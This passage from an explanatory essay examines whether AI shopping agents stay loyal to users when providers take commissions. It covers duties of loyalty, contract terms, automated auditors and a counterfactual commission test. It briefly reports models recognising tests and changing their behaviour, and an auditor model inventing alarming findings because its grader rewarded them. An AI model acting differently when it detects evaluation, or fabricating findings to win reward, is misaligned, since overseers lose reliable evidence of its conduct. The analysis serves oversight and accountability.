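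Testing has the same weakness as training. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that faced a choice between a user and a grader, recognised it as a test, and sided with the user for that reason. A model's written reasoning may not reveal that it is aware of being tested. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

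### When the provider wants the steering

None of this training addresses the other cause of disloyalty, where the model works properly but follows disloyal instructions from the provider. A developer could train its model to refuse instructions to secretly favour a partner. But the provider could switch to another developer's model, or steer users without involving the model at all. For example, its search tool could remove the $425 shop from the results before they reach the model. A perfectly loyal model would then buy at $450 and honestly report that this was the lowest price it had found.

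Stopping this requires a duty of loyalty that binds the company and makes it give up any secret profits. To enforce that duty, an investigator would have to inspect ranking software and system prompts as well as contracts and accounts.

A provider could also accept such a duty by contract. Greenwood surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none did. Companies that sell software to lawyers often do. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), an appeal court extended the privilege protecting a client's conversations with a lawyer to an outsider who works as the lawyer's agent and is needed for the legal advice. Software companies therefore agree to act as a law firm's confidential agent, because lawyers could not safely use their products otherwise. Greenwood suggests that AI providers could sell the same commitment to anyone who wants it. Voluntary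 contracts would probably protect professional users first, because law firms have the skill and motive to insist on such terms and a typical shopper does not.

Automated auditors could help find hidden instructions. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to question other models whose system prompts contained a planted behaviour. The trained model scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and rarely raised a false alarm. In earlier attempts, the auditor had learned to invent alarming findings because its grader rewarded them. Such an auditor might notice that a shopping agent keeps returning to one shop, but it would have to search independently to discover a shop that the provider's search tool had removed.

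### A test for an AI agent already in use

The most direct test of loyalty would change who pays the provider and keep everything else the same. In the example, a tester would run the purchase with no commission, then with one from the $450 shop, then with one from the $425 shop. A loyal AI agent would buy at $425 every time. If it switched to $450 only when that shop paid, the commission must have caused the change. The run with no commission is necessary because Chu and Hou found that a model may favour a famous brand without any payment.

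The tester should use the whole product, including its system prompt, search tool and ranking software, because any of them could steer the user. The test requests should look like those of ordinary customers, so that neither the model nor the company can easily detect them. Identical goods give the clearest results. For options that differ, such as hotels or clothes, the tester could ask people who do not know about the commission to judge which one best fits the request.

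A tester needs many purchases to detect slight steering. If a commission raises the share of the time an AI agent chooses a particular shop from 50% to 55%, the tester needs about 1,600 purchases with the commission and 1,600 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is a large number for a consumer group, though a very small one for a provider with a million users.

An outsider cannot switch a commission on and off, so the provider would have to run the test under supervision, or a regulator would need the power to order it. The provider's logs could also provide evidence. If a commission deal with a shop began on 1 March, and purchases from that shop rose the next day without any change in prices or delivery times, the provider would need to explain the increase. The test would also need repeating, since a provider can rewrite its system prompt the day after passing.

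A provider with a legal agent's duties would breach them by taking a secret commission, even if its AI agent's results were perfect. If the AI agent always bought at $425 and the shop charging that price was secretly paying the provider, the purchases would look flawless, and only the provider's accounts would reveal the payment.
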